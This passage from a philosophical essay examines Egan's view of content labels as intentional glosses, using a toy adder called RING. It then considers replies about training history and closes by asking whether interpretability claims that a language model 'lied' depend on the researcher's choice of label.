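Researchers could avoid the problem by treating labels as useful descriptions. Egan defends a view of this kind in *How to Think about Mental Content*. Egan argues that a computational theory of vision or movement has to state which mathematical function a mechanism computes. That function gives the mechanism's states a mathematical content, which would be the same if the mechanism were in an ear instead of an eye. Contents such as *edge* or *fly* belong to what Egan calls an intentional gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability researchers want to explain.

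No natural relation between a state and the world determines the gloss. Researchers choose it partly for convenience, so Egan thinks it is "something of a fool's errand" to look for the one correct content of the frog's state. Mistakes are possible only relative to a task. In poor light, a visual mechanism may compute its usual function and still misidentify a shadow as an edge, because computing that function is then not enough for seeing what is there.

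Egan's example comes close to a disjunctive label. A mechanism responds to edges on Earth, while an identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows. A textbook for both planets describes the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. No fact about nature makes "edgedows" a worse label than "edge". But the textbook's sales on Earth fall, because readers there need an appendix to work out what the mechanism does for them.

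On this view, RING's mathematical content could be addition modulo 100, and its gloss could be "the sum is 30", because people want to explain how it adds. Given 60 + 70, the machine computes its usual function but fails at its task. This keeps the appeal of the two-part label without requiring two facts about what state 30 represents. The 10% error rate would be correct for anyone interested in sums, but irrelevant to someone studying the circle.

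The mathematical content is less secure than this suggests. Egan accepts that describing a real device as an adder involves some idealisation, because addition covers infinitely many numbers. A theorist could therefore describe RING as an ordinary adder that runs out of states at 99. Its answer to 60 + 70 would then be wrong according to the mathematical content as well as the gloss. So the choice between sum and remainder can also arise for the mathematical content, which was supposed to be free of it.

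#### The reply

Landau and Keren agree that engineers can call a model's states "representations", and describe, compare and change them, without a theory of content. A label that predicts when a feature is active, or what strengthening it will do, needs no further justification. But Landau and Keren argue that a researcher who also claims that a model represents reality has to explain what fixes the content of its states.

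Like Shea, Williams uses what training rewarded to choose between contents, so the choice does not depend on anyone's convenience. RING's checker rewarded whole sums, and this would be true even if every researcher were interested only in remainders. Training history can therefore favour one content over another before anyone chooses a gloss.

Egan could accept these facts about training and still deny that they amount to content. The theory could include the circle, the rewards and the problems RING was given, and would then explain every success and failure. Saying that state 30 "represents" the sum would make the explanation easier to follow but add no further fact. This is hard to refute for RING, because the complete list of facts is short and every prediction follows from it.

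Treating labels as glosses is less satisfactory when a researcher reports that a model has lied, because the report implies that the model represented one thing and wrote another. Suppose one investigator labels a state "this is true" and a second labels it "most texts agree with this". When the model repeats a common false belief, the state is mistaken under the first label but may be accurate under the second. When the model instead writes the correct answer while the state is active, the first investigator may conclude that it wrote something it represented as false, and the second only that it departed from what most texts contain. If each label is only a gloss, neither investigator is wrong, and whether the model lied depends on which label the report uses.
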